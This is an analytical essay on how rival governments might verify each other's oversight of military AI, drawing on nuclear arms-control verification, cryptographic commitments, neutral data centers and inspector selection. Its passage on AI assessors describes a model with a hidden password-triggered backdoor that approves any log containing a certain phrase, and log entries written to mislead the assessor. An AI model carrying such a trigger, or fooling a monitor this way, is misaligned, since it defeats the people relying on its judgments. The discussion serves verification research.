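The United States, Russia and the IAEA came close to such a machine in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries wanted to put plutonium from their weapons programs under permanent international monitoring, although some details of the material were secret. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything classified. They found none, so they chose sensitive instruments behind a barrier.

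The equipment would have tested each sealed container for three attributes: whether it held plutonium, whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as in American and Russian weapons), and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Inspectors would have seen only whether the container passed. The working group planned its samples to detect a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock, which it thought might indicate a strategic change. By the previous section's arithmetic, inspectors who applied that standard to a strike log would need to sample about 299 entries.

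A pass would not have shown that the plutonium came from a warhead. The parties had considered verifying that too, but decided it would raise far greater security concerns.

In 2002 the working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The group had designed the system itself, and no host had tried to cheat it. The project ended for political reasons. The new Bush administration withdrew American support for a disarmament agenda that included it, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. Scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

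Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so leaking a warhead's design to its inspectors would have exposed British secrets and broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hoibraten (2011), the two countries agreed on a single design and each built a prototype. The device ran on batteries, used ordinary commercial parts and tested only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold.

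In 2012 the partners tried the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. They improved the analysis and ran another test in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom explain that this let them estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory. Two governments could likewise measure the error rates of a machine that checked military AI by giving it a thousand invented strike logs, some containing planted violations. However, those rates would cover only the kinds of cheating the governments had thought of.

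A good detector may achieve little if inspectors cannot check the setting in which it is used, as a 2010 exercise showed. Norwegians played inspectors visiting a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the warhead containers were made or provide plans of the building. The inspectors could not tell whether someone might fool the detector from outside, and they left without a workable inspection strategy.

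### Comparing warheads without recording their design

A clever fake might have all the agreed attributes. Inspectors could instead compare each warhead with one that is almost certainly real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking this reference warhead from a deployed missile, picked at random on a surprise visit. A state relies on its deployed warheads to deter attack, so it is unlikely to have put fakes on those missiles.

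*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes how to make the comparison without recording the design. In mathematics, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the paper's physical version, neutrons pass through the warhead into a bank of detectors that count them. Beforehand, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

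Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one spot. The host loads the detector there with 700. It ends at 1,000, like all the others, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake that let 450 neutrons through would bring the detector to 1,150.

A cheating host could load 550 for the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the known warhead and which goes behind the one under test. Half the time, the set loaded for the fake sits behind the real warhead and reads 850. A cheating host would pass five rounds about 3% of the time.

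Scientists later built a laboratory version, which they described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). No treaty has used it.

### Who touched it last?

Every barrier has to satisfy both the host, who worries that the device might record or transmit secrets, and the inspector, who worries that it might pass a fake. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) uses the usual terms for the two checks, certification by the host and authentication by the inspector.

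If the inspector brings the device, the host won't let it near a warhead until its own engineers have taken it apart. But once the host has had the device to itself, the inspector can't be sure that it still reports accurately. If the inspector takes it away to check, the host has to examine it again, because either side could tamper with the device while alone with it.

New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, dealt with this by compromise. If the inspecting side supplied its own equipment, it had to send that equipment, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment to be used, with the inspectors present, and it stored the equipment between visits.

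Harack and colleagues argue that taking turns cannot solve the problem in general, and propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides examine the hardware together. They say taking turns might work if tests are quick and cheap, because the two sides could then keep testing in a random order for an indefinite time, so that neither could plan on having the last turn.

Joint design helps because both sides know what should be inside the device and can use random selection to check that nothing else is there. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement, and both sides watch it from then on. The inspector takes the other nine home and dismantles them. If the host rigged one unit, there is a 10% chance that it is used for the measurement and a 90% chance that the inspector takes it home. If the host rigged two or more, the inspector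 is certain to take home at least one of them. The host keeps the unit used for the measurement, which may hold secrets. It can also use random selection to protect itself against devices the inspector supplies. In the British–Norwegian exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012).

Dismantling nine units helps only if the inspector can recognize a rigged one. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image such a chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical.

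Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a barrier with no digital chips to address this problem (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). It has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons take longer to arrive, so the circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal, and a row of lights displays the count. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam, so the inspector can compare two counts but cannot work out what either one means.

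The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead part, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with a part in the factory or in transit, and they have not worked out how to check the detector, the cables or the neutron source. But 500 visible parts are far easier to check than one modern chip. Scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy are working on related methods, which is encouraging because a solution needs to be designed jointly.

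A device built from 500 resistors and transistors could not examine a targeting model. The approach can still work for military AI if the part that both governments must trust only has to do something very simple, such as fixing the contents of a record so they can't be changed later.

### Sealing a strike log

A state can keep a record secret while publishing a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short code computed from the record by a public formula. Publishing the code makes it much harder to backdate an approval or alter a log.

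Suppose four strikes come up for approval in one night. The state adds a random number to each record and runs the formula. The codes below are invented, and a real one would typically have 64 characters.

| Strike | Secret record | Secret random number | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved 02:14, officer 31 | 580217 | 9C4E |
| 2 | Approved 02:31, officer 12 | 113946 | 07B1 |
| 3 | Refused 02:40, officer 31 | 902665 | E52A |
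| 4 | Approved 03:05, officer 8 | 447380 | 3D90 |

A year later an inspector asks to see strike 3. The state hands over that record and its random number but keeps the other three records secret. The inspector runs the formula, gets E52A and knows that the record has not changed since that night. If the officer had approved the strike and somebody had since altered the entry, the code would be completely different. No known computer could find another record that gives the same code.

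The random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, a laptop could try every possible record in about a second, because 40 officers, 1,440 minutes in a day and two possible decisions allow only 115,200 records. In practice, the random numbers would be much longer than six digits, so that nobody could try them all either.

The state can publish one code for the whole log instead of one for each strike. It combines the strikes' codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one code remains. To open one entry in a log of 1,000, it reveals that entry and ten intermediate codes. Harack and colleagues point out that publishing a single code also hides how many devices a military is operating, at least at first.

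*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed using commitments for autonomous weapons. The state could commit to a weapon's records soon after an attack and open them much later, perhaps after the war. Harack and colleagues add that releasing the codes in daily or weekly batches would reveal less about operations. They think even a delay of years might deter some abuses, although a rival would probably trust the system less.

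An adversary should insist on choosing which entries to open, and on choosing only after it has the codes. Otherwise, the state could commit to a hundred accurate entries and a thousand doubtful ones and open only the accurate ones.

Commitments do not show that the log is complete, but a wartime adversary can partly check this because it knows where many of the strikes hit. It could name 50 of them and ask the state to open the matching entries. If the state couldn't produce an entry, either the log was incomplete or someone else had carried out that strike. This check would not work for strikes that were called off, or between rivals who had never fought each other.

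### A data center that neither side controls

Opening an entry still shows it to someone. Harack and colleagues would avoid even that by opening records where only a computer can read them. The inspected state and its rival would jointly build, guard and monitor a neutral data center, probably in a third country, and nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. A check would go as follows:

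1. Computers in the inspected state's own data center produce commitments to everything they run, and the rival receives the codes.
2. The state sends the true records to the neutral data center in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes.
4. The same computers run the rival's tests on the records. Parts of the tests are secret too, because a state that knew them could prepare for them.
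5. Both governments receive the result, and the computers erase the records.

The neutral computers would rely on confidential computing, in which the hardware runs agreed code on data that nobody else, not even the machine's operator, can read. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of which code is running. NVIDIA's recent AI chips already have this feature. Each government could read the shared code before it ran and test any parts that the other had hidden.

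Hidden tests would revive the host's old fear, since a test described as a check on approvals might really be designed to find the location of a base. Harack and colleagues suggest developing public tests that both governments could use to check what the hidden ones measure, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

The hardware is also vulnerable, and physical attacks have already defeated commercial secure chips. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not intend the security features on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The danger is greatest in the inspected state's own buildings, where its engineers could have years alone with the chips. Inspectors would therefore have to check the hardware there first, and cameras and other sensors would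 have to monitor it afterward.

Governments could avoid depending entirely on the AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes separate devices that record the data passing between chips or measure how much power they use. Both governments could examine these devices more easily than they could an AI chip, and could attach some versions to chips already in service. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both the chip features and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress.

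The plan also covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a large model. It would not cover a small model on a drone or a review board's minutes. A military could voluntarily send its board's minutes and strike logs to the neutral data center, but the adversary would again have to ask whether the military had sent them all.

Militaries have another reason to hesitate, because a rival that knows where their computers are can bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting AI hardware into shipping containers. Inspectors from both sides would examine and seal each container, and the military could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending signals to show that nobody had opened it. The idea is speculative, and the signals themselves might help a rival find the container. If chips broke, the military would also have to either return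 the container to the inspectors or accept less computing power.

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could make a few key data centers verifiable in about a year. But they have not settled how to monitor a neutral data center while keeping it safe from hackers. Cutting it off from all outside networks would protect the secrets but stop either government from monitoring it remotely.

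### One bit at a time

A computer can confirm that an approval came before a strike, but it may struggle to judge whether the officer's stated reason made sense. For such questions, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors into the neutral data center to read material that the inspected state had agreed to show them. An assessor could send out only a yes or a no for each judgment, using something as simple as a flag that both governments can see from outside the building.

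The assessors would still know the secrets after they left. In milder versions of the plan, they could not work for any government or major AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, they would live and work in isolated places for years. Harack and colleagues consider isolation unworkable in most cases, but might reserve it for a dispute that threatened to end an important agreement.

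A yes-or-no answer can be enough for the adversary, because a "yes" from an assessor gives as much assurance of compliance as a long clean report from an equally strict inspector.

Many yes-or-no answers together can reveal a great deal. Twenty can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to locate a missile battery to within one square kilometer in a country of a million square kilometers. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how many an assessor could answer.

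An AI model could do the assessor's job and then have its memory erased, which would avoid the need to restrict a human assessor's later career. It could also read every entry in a log of 100,000 approvals, which no human team could do in a reasonable time. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could verify complex properties without leaking information, but only if the technology develops favorably.

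Both sides would find it hard to trust an AI assessor, because whoever trained it may also have been the last to handle it, with no one else present. Harack and colleagues worry about models with abilities that appear only when someone enters a password. An assessor with a similar flaw might approve any log that contained a certain phrase, and no current test could reliably rule that out. The inspected state might also write log entries designed to mislead the assessor.

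An adversary could supply its own AI assessor if the assessor were erased afterwards. A state would not let a rival's officer read its strike logs, but it might let a rival's model read them on a sealed computer that could send out only one bit and would then be wiped. The adversary would have little reason to doubt a "yes" from a model it had trained. The inspected state would still run some risk, since the model might use the bit to reveal something else or to report a violation that had not happened. Whenever the answer was "no", the state could ask for a second assessor from a neutral country.

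| | Human assessor | AI assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory afterward | Cannot be erased, so restrictions on work or travel may follow | Computers can erase it, if both sides trust the hardware |
| How much it can read | A small sample | The whole log |
| Main reason for doubt | Loyalty, pressure or bribery | Hidden behavior from training, or misleading entries |

### Why a true record may not be enough

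Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of effort, checks on AI-enabled weapons would achieve far less than checks on data centers. A weapon leaves the inspected building, and its owner can load different software the next day. The formula that produces a commitment can turn a whole model into a code, so inspectors could in theory compare the model inside a drone with the one the review board approved. They might even check the wreckage of a crashed drone. But the drone would need hardware that reported the code correctly and kept the model secret from whoever held the drone, and nobody is known to have built such hardware. Disclosing almost any detail of a weapon's design could also help an enemy defeat it.

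Logs of how a weapon was used require less new technology. Harack and colleagues think such logs would need only minor changes to how data move, though long missions might produce more data than a weapon could store. The difficulty is turning a rule into a test that a computer can run. A computer can easily check whether an officer approved a strike, but whether the strike complied with the laws of war depends on what the officer knew, the target's military value and how many civilians were nearby.

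Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that a more basic obstacle is the lack of any objective measurement that could reveal a harmful AI outcome in advance. They add that methods for looking inside models are too immature to settle disputes between experts. Nuclear verification, by contrast, relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same.

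They are right about a model's behavior, but any government can check for itself whether a log matches its published code, and the answer is exact. In that respect a log is easier to verify than plutonium, where every measurement has some error. But a match proves only that nobody has changed the log, which may still record an approval that an officer gave without looking at the target.

A state could make its log more informative by recording how long each officer had the target's file open, but officers could leave files open while they did something else. Good judgment about bad targets would be harder to fake. During exercises, the military could add some obviously wrong targets, such as a hospital, to the queue and commit to the officers' decisions. The neutral data center would then report only whether the officers had refused at least 95% of the wrong targets, much as the British–Norwegian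 device reported only whether a ratio was above a threshold. The adversary would learn something about the officers' judgment without seeing a real target, though officers may be more careful in an exercise than in the middle of the night during a war.

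## Whose inspectors would both sides accept?

Even a sealed computer needs people to check the hardware, watch the host's engineers, and judge the cases a program can't. The adversary has to believe those people, and the inspected state has to let them in. The Pentagon would admit a cleared American accountant, for example, but China probably wouldn't believe what the accountant reported. China would probably believe one of its own intelligence officers, whom the Pentagon would not let in.

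### Sending your own officers

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its inspection protocol, in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, required every inspector to be a citizen of the inspecting side.

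This rule removes most of the problem of belief, because the inspectors worked for the government they had to convince. In Kydd's first model, a messenger has to be biased toward the listener to be believed. The inspectors also didn't need the host's permission to report home. The protocol barred them from disclosing what they learned without their own government's consent, whereas originator control would have required the inspected state's consent.

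The hosts could tolerate enemy officers because the protocol strictly limited what they saw:

- They could enter any structure at a declared site that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but could examine the missile itself only from outside.
- They could bring measuring tapes, scales and radiation detectors. Only the host could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.
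- Escorts could go everywhere with them, and most visits lasted at most 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed.
- Someone from each side signed every measurement. If the escorts could not explain something odd, the question went into the inspection report with the photographs.

Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. An American commander at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk told a reporter he was "paid to be skeptical". An official history, also hosted by FAS, describes the Soviet team that arrived in Magna, Utah, in July 1988. The plant there had 400 to 500 vehicle movements a week, and the team checked every vehicle that left. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod to see whether a load could be the first stage of an American Pershing II missile. They also walked the two-mile fence at random times.

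Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their own inspectors were treated in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Utah to see for themselves. Each side could expect the other to copy any obstruction, which probably protected access better than the written rules did. Years of contact also built trust, and one participant told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers on both sides had "grown up together". Friendships between inspectors and hosts help settle small disputes, though they might also make an inspector slower to accuse the host of cheating.

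The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons also used national inspectors. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 visits a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered. The *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* (FAS copy) gave inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats, but the host could have an inspector recalled for breaking the rules.

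Very little of this system remains. The two countries stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that, for the first time in over 50 years, no treaty limits American or Russian long-range nuclear forces. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

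The INF Treaty's missile ban had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, it therefore had no right to examine the weapon. Russia refused to let American inspectors see it, according to The Moscow Times (2018), and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Believable inspectors who see very little

Inspectors with a tape measure can identify a banned missile by its outer dimensions. But to check whether a review board had done its work, a Chinese officer would have to read its files or question its members, and the Pentagon would be far less willing to allow that than to open a missile shed to inspectors.

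Suppose China's own officers had such poor access that they would catch only 40 of every 100 cheating states. If they also wrongly accused 5 of every 100 honest ones, a clean report from them would raise Beijing's belief in compliance from 50% to about 61%. Now suppose an outside inspectorate had enough access to catch 80 of every 100 cheating states, but Beijing thought there was an even chance that Washington controlled it. If a controlled inspectorate cleared cheating states as readily as honest ones, a clean report would raise Beijing's belief from 50% to about 62%. In this example, doubt about the inspectors' loyalty weakens a clean report about as much as very poor access does.

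Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence relies mainly on national inspectors. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, and a joint technical body would have to give both countries everything it received. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing before it began, and they could not take any data away. Auditors from both countries could work inside organizations whose research was hard to distinguish from banned research.

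The draft is weaker where one side suspects the other of hiding something. A challenge inspection would need consensus on an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. If both agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours to a team that both the accuser and the accused had approved. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. Its commentary acknowledges that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, the buildings an adversary checking military AI would most want to enter.

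Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty stood outside the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two countries alone were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty, but they needed the host countries' consent to inspect there, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. If American targeting software ran at a base in Germany or Japan, a Chinese team would need permission from the German or Japanese government as well as the American one.

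### When the host calls the inspectors spies

If an international agency does the inspecting, the host doesn't have to admit enemy officers, and the adversary may have a seat on the agency's governing board. But several governments have accused such agencies of spying or bias, and some of what they said was true.

| Inspectorate | Documented | Alleged |
|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission in Iraq, 1991–1999 | The commission intercepted Iraqi communications to find hidden weapons, with help from several governments. American officials told reporters in 1999 that US spies had worked on its teams. | The United States used the intercepts to choose bombing targets in December 1998. |
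| IAEA in Iran, 2025 | The agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on June 12. Israel attacked Iran the next day. | The agency's head worked with Israel, and the agency leaked the names of Iranian scientists. The agency rejects the charge of bias, and Iran has not publicly proved these claims. |
| OPCW, mainly over Syria, since 2018 | Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with equipment for hacking the OPCW's network. Two former inspectors disputed its report on a chlorine attack in Douma. | Western governments dictated the findings against Syria. Russia also denies the hacking attempt. |

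Most of the Special Commission's inspectors were on loan from governments, and the commission depended on those governments for intelligence and equipment. Rolf Ekéus, its first chairman, said in 2002 that governments had tried to use the inspections to learn things outside the commission's task, such as Saddam Hussein's movements. The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing of December 1998, and the commission never went back. A year later the UN created a successor whose staff worked for the UN itself.

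Iraq had hidden weapons programs in the early 1990s, and the inspectors uncovered much of what it had concealed. The spying did not make those findings false. It mainly hurt the commission on the host's side of the double test, since a government that expects spies will restrict even honest inspectors. An inspectorate for military AI could easily repeat the commission's mistake. Most people who understand the leading models work in the United States or China, so an agency would be tempted to borrow staff and tools from the governments it was inspecting.

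Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA within two weeks of Israel's first strikes, and the agency's remaining inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August. Iran and the agency agreed on a new arrangement in September, but Iran declared it void in November, after the UN had restored sanctions and the agency's board had passed another critical resolution. Even without a leak, Iran had some reason to resent inspection, because for years the agency had reported to its board, where the United States has a seat, how much uranium Iran had enriched and at which plants. A state whose AI oversight files passed through a similar board would have the same reason for resentment, and might stop cooperating at the start of a war, when the adversary would most want inspectors there.

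Russia's charges against the OPCW are weaker evidence of bias because Russia was defending its ally Syria. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds in 2023 to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the Douma attack. An earlier inquiry had found that the two dissenting inspectors lacked access to all the evidence. Russia also objected when members voted in 2018 to let the organization identify who had used chemical weapons, arguing that this went beyond the treaty. It lost its seat on the executive council in a 2023 vote, and can now cite both votes as proof that the organization is against it, whatever the inspectors find.

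The United States has pressured the same agency. In 2002 it led a campaign that removed the OPCW's first director general, José Bustani, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Washington complained about his management, but Bustani says the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated the case for war. Although that motive remains disputed, an adversary could reasonably fear that the head of an AI inspectorate would remember the dismissal and hesitate to oppose Washington.

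### Neutral countries in Korea

The 1953 armistice that stopped the Korean War created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The armistice barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or new kinds of weapons, and the commission stationed inspection teams at five ports of entry in each half of the country to check. The armistice defined neutral countries as those whose forces had not fought in the war. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist allies of the Soviet Union.

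Each pair had half the votes, so the commission often could not agree on what its teams had seen. The Swiss and Swedish members complained that the North obstructed inspections and that the Poles and Czechoslovaks blocked investigations. In 1956 the UN Command made the teams leave the South. The next year it said it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in early 1958. The inspections ended partly because of the deadlock and partly because the United States wanted to modernize its forces.

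A separate commission, which handled prisoners who refused to go home, had the same four members plus India as chair. It could decide by majority vote, so India could break a tie between the two pairs. The commission had many other problems, including prisoners who refused to attend the interviews it arranged, but an odd number of members at least allows an inspectorate to reach a finding.

There are also fewer neutral countries than before. Poland, the Czech Republic and Sweden now belong to NATO, so Switzerland is the only one of the original four outside a military alliance. Russia no longer accepts Switzerland as neutral, because Switzerland joined the European Union's sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That summer Russia refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Russia.

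Switzerland's reputation had already suffered from the Crypto AG affair. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the firm in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. German intelligence sold its share in the 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 and had later benefited from the arrangement.

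The affair matters for AI inspection because Crypto AG's customers had trusted its equipment partly for its country of origin. If a Swiss team brought Swiss-made devices to examine a strike log, the host would have good reason to take them apart. The inquiry shows that a neutral country's intelligence service can cooperate with a great power without most of its government knowing, so a promise from that government would not be enough to reassure the host. The inquiry does not show that Swiss officers in Korea or Swiss diplomats elsewhere were dishonest.

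Brazil, India and Singapore all deal with both Washington and Beijing, and might be more acceptable today. But each has its own interests. India has fought China on their shared border, for example, and Singapore buys American fighter aircraft. A neutral government would probably find it hardest to publish an unfavorable finding about a country it depended on for trade or weapons. It would also have to keep both sides' spies from getting what its inspectors learned.

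### What happens when each side can veto names

If no single country's inspectors satisfy both governments, the two could form a joint team. Each would choose some members and could reject some of the other's choices. Brazil and Argentina already run a joint inspectorate staffed by both countries, though they were on much better terms than the United States and China are.

Vetoes could leave a team that both sides trust or one that merely poses no threat to the host. Suppose six candidates would catch 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 of every 100 cheating states. The host strikes out the best two and the adversary the worst two, leaving the candidates who would catch 70 and 60. If the governments choose between them at random, a clean report raises the adversary's belief that the host is honest from 50% to about 73%, again assuming that inspectors clear 95 of every 100 honest states. With unlimited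 vetoes, the host could leave only the weakest candidate, and a clean report would raise that belief to only about 61%.

Giving each side the same number of vetoes does not guarantee a fair result either. The host fears skilled inspectors and the adversary fears disloyal ones, so they may strike names for different reasons. If the adversary suspected the candidates who would catch 70 and 60 of working for the host, and used both of its vetoes on them, the remaining two would catch only 50 and 40. A clean report would then raise belief to about 63%.

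In September 2023 Iran barred several IAEA inspectors, which it had a legal right to do. The agency's head said they made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country. The agency could still inspect, but it lost some of the people who best understood Iran's enrichment plants.

The INF Treaty's veto did less harm. Each side could list up to 200 inspectors, and the other had 20 days to object to a name. Every replacement was a citizen of the inspecting side, so the Soviet Union could not use a rejection to get an inspector from a friendlier country. After those 20 days, the host could remove an inspector only on narrower grounds, such as a crime or a breach of the inspection rules, though the host itself decided whether they applied. A joint team for military AI could copy the early deadline, cap later removals, and publish how many people each side had rejected.

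The two governments would also need to know enough qualified people to choose from. Daley proposes that a "cleared or jointly trusted panel" handle sensitive tests of monitoring methods, publishing its conclusions and their uncertainty but not its methods. Daley warns that the panel could not reassure both governments if either distrusted its conclusions or how it protected information. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that the nuclear test ban treaty later used, as a partial precedent. AI changes too fast for another 20-year effort, so Daley suggests that countries start with parallel or unofficial exercises in short cycles. These could also show each government which foreign experts were competent and discreet before it had to approve anyone for a real inspection.

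Members of a mixed team can have different levels of access. The adversary's members could draw the file numbers, check the published codes and watch the seals, none of which requires reading a secret. Specialists approved by both sides would read the files, perhaps inside a neutral data center, and give yes-or-no answers. Each member would report separately instead of negotiating a common text, which would avoid a deadlock like the one in Korea. If the specialists said yes but the adversary's members said the host had chosen the files, the adversary would know to discount the answer.

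The host would still run a risk, because the adversary's members could refuse to endorse an honest inspection for political reasons. Recording the draw of files on video would help, because other governments could then check any complaint about it. The plan also needs specialists who can spot a forged test report. If vetoes have removed them all, nobody in the room may be able to judge the files properly, even if the draw is fair.

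### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have offered

None of the three governments appears to have publicly offered to let foreigners inspect the oversight of its military AI. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", which would use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

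China supports human control of AI weapons in general terms, and repeated that position in a November 2025 government paper on arms control. Russia has argued at the UN that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. That November, Russia and the United States both voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia's position rules out both an outside standard and an outside inspector, because a state that defines human control for itself can always say it has complied.

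At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed nonbinding principles that encouraged them to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not endorse even this very mild request for openness.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have moved faster since then. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI by September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month, they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). A channel would let one side ask about a particular incident, such as a drone that strayed off course, though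 the answer would still be the other government's own account.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, American, Chinese and Russian negotiators were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Croucher's summary of what the three leaders agreed covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

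On the same trip, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). "Involved" could mean that an officer examines each target, or only that someone switched the system on.

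Reciprocal inspection would also require both governments to think the exchange was fair. China has refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. In AI, Daley expects the leading country to be the reluctant one. A country that thought it could gain a lasting advantage would have little reason to let its rival monitor its progress, though the country behind might welcome warning of that progress. The two governments may find it easier to let each other inspect how targeting decisions are reviewed than to share information about their most advanced models, because both have reason to fear a war started by a faulty system. They would first have to write down what an officer must do before a strike, because inspectors from any country would need a rule to check against.
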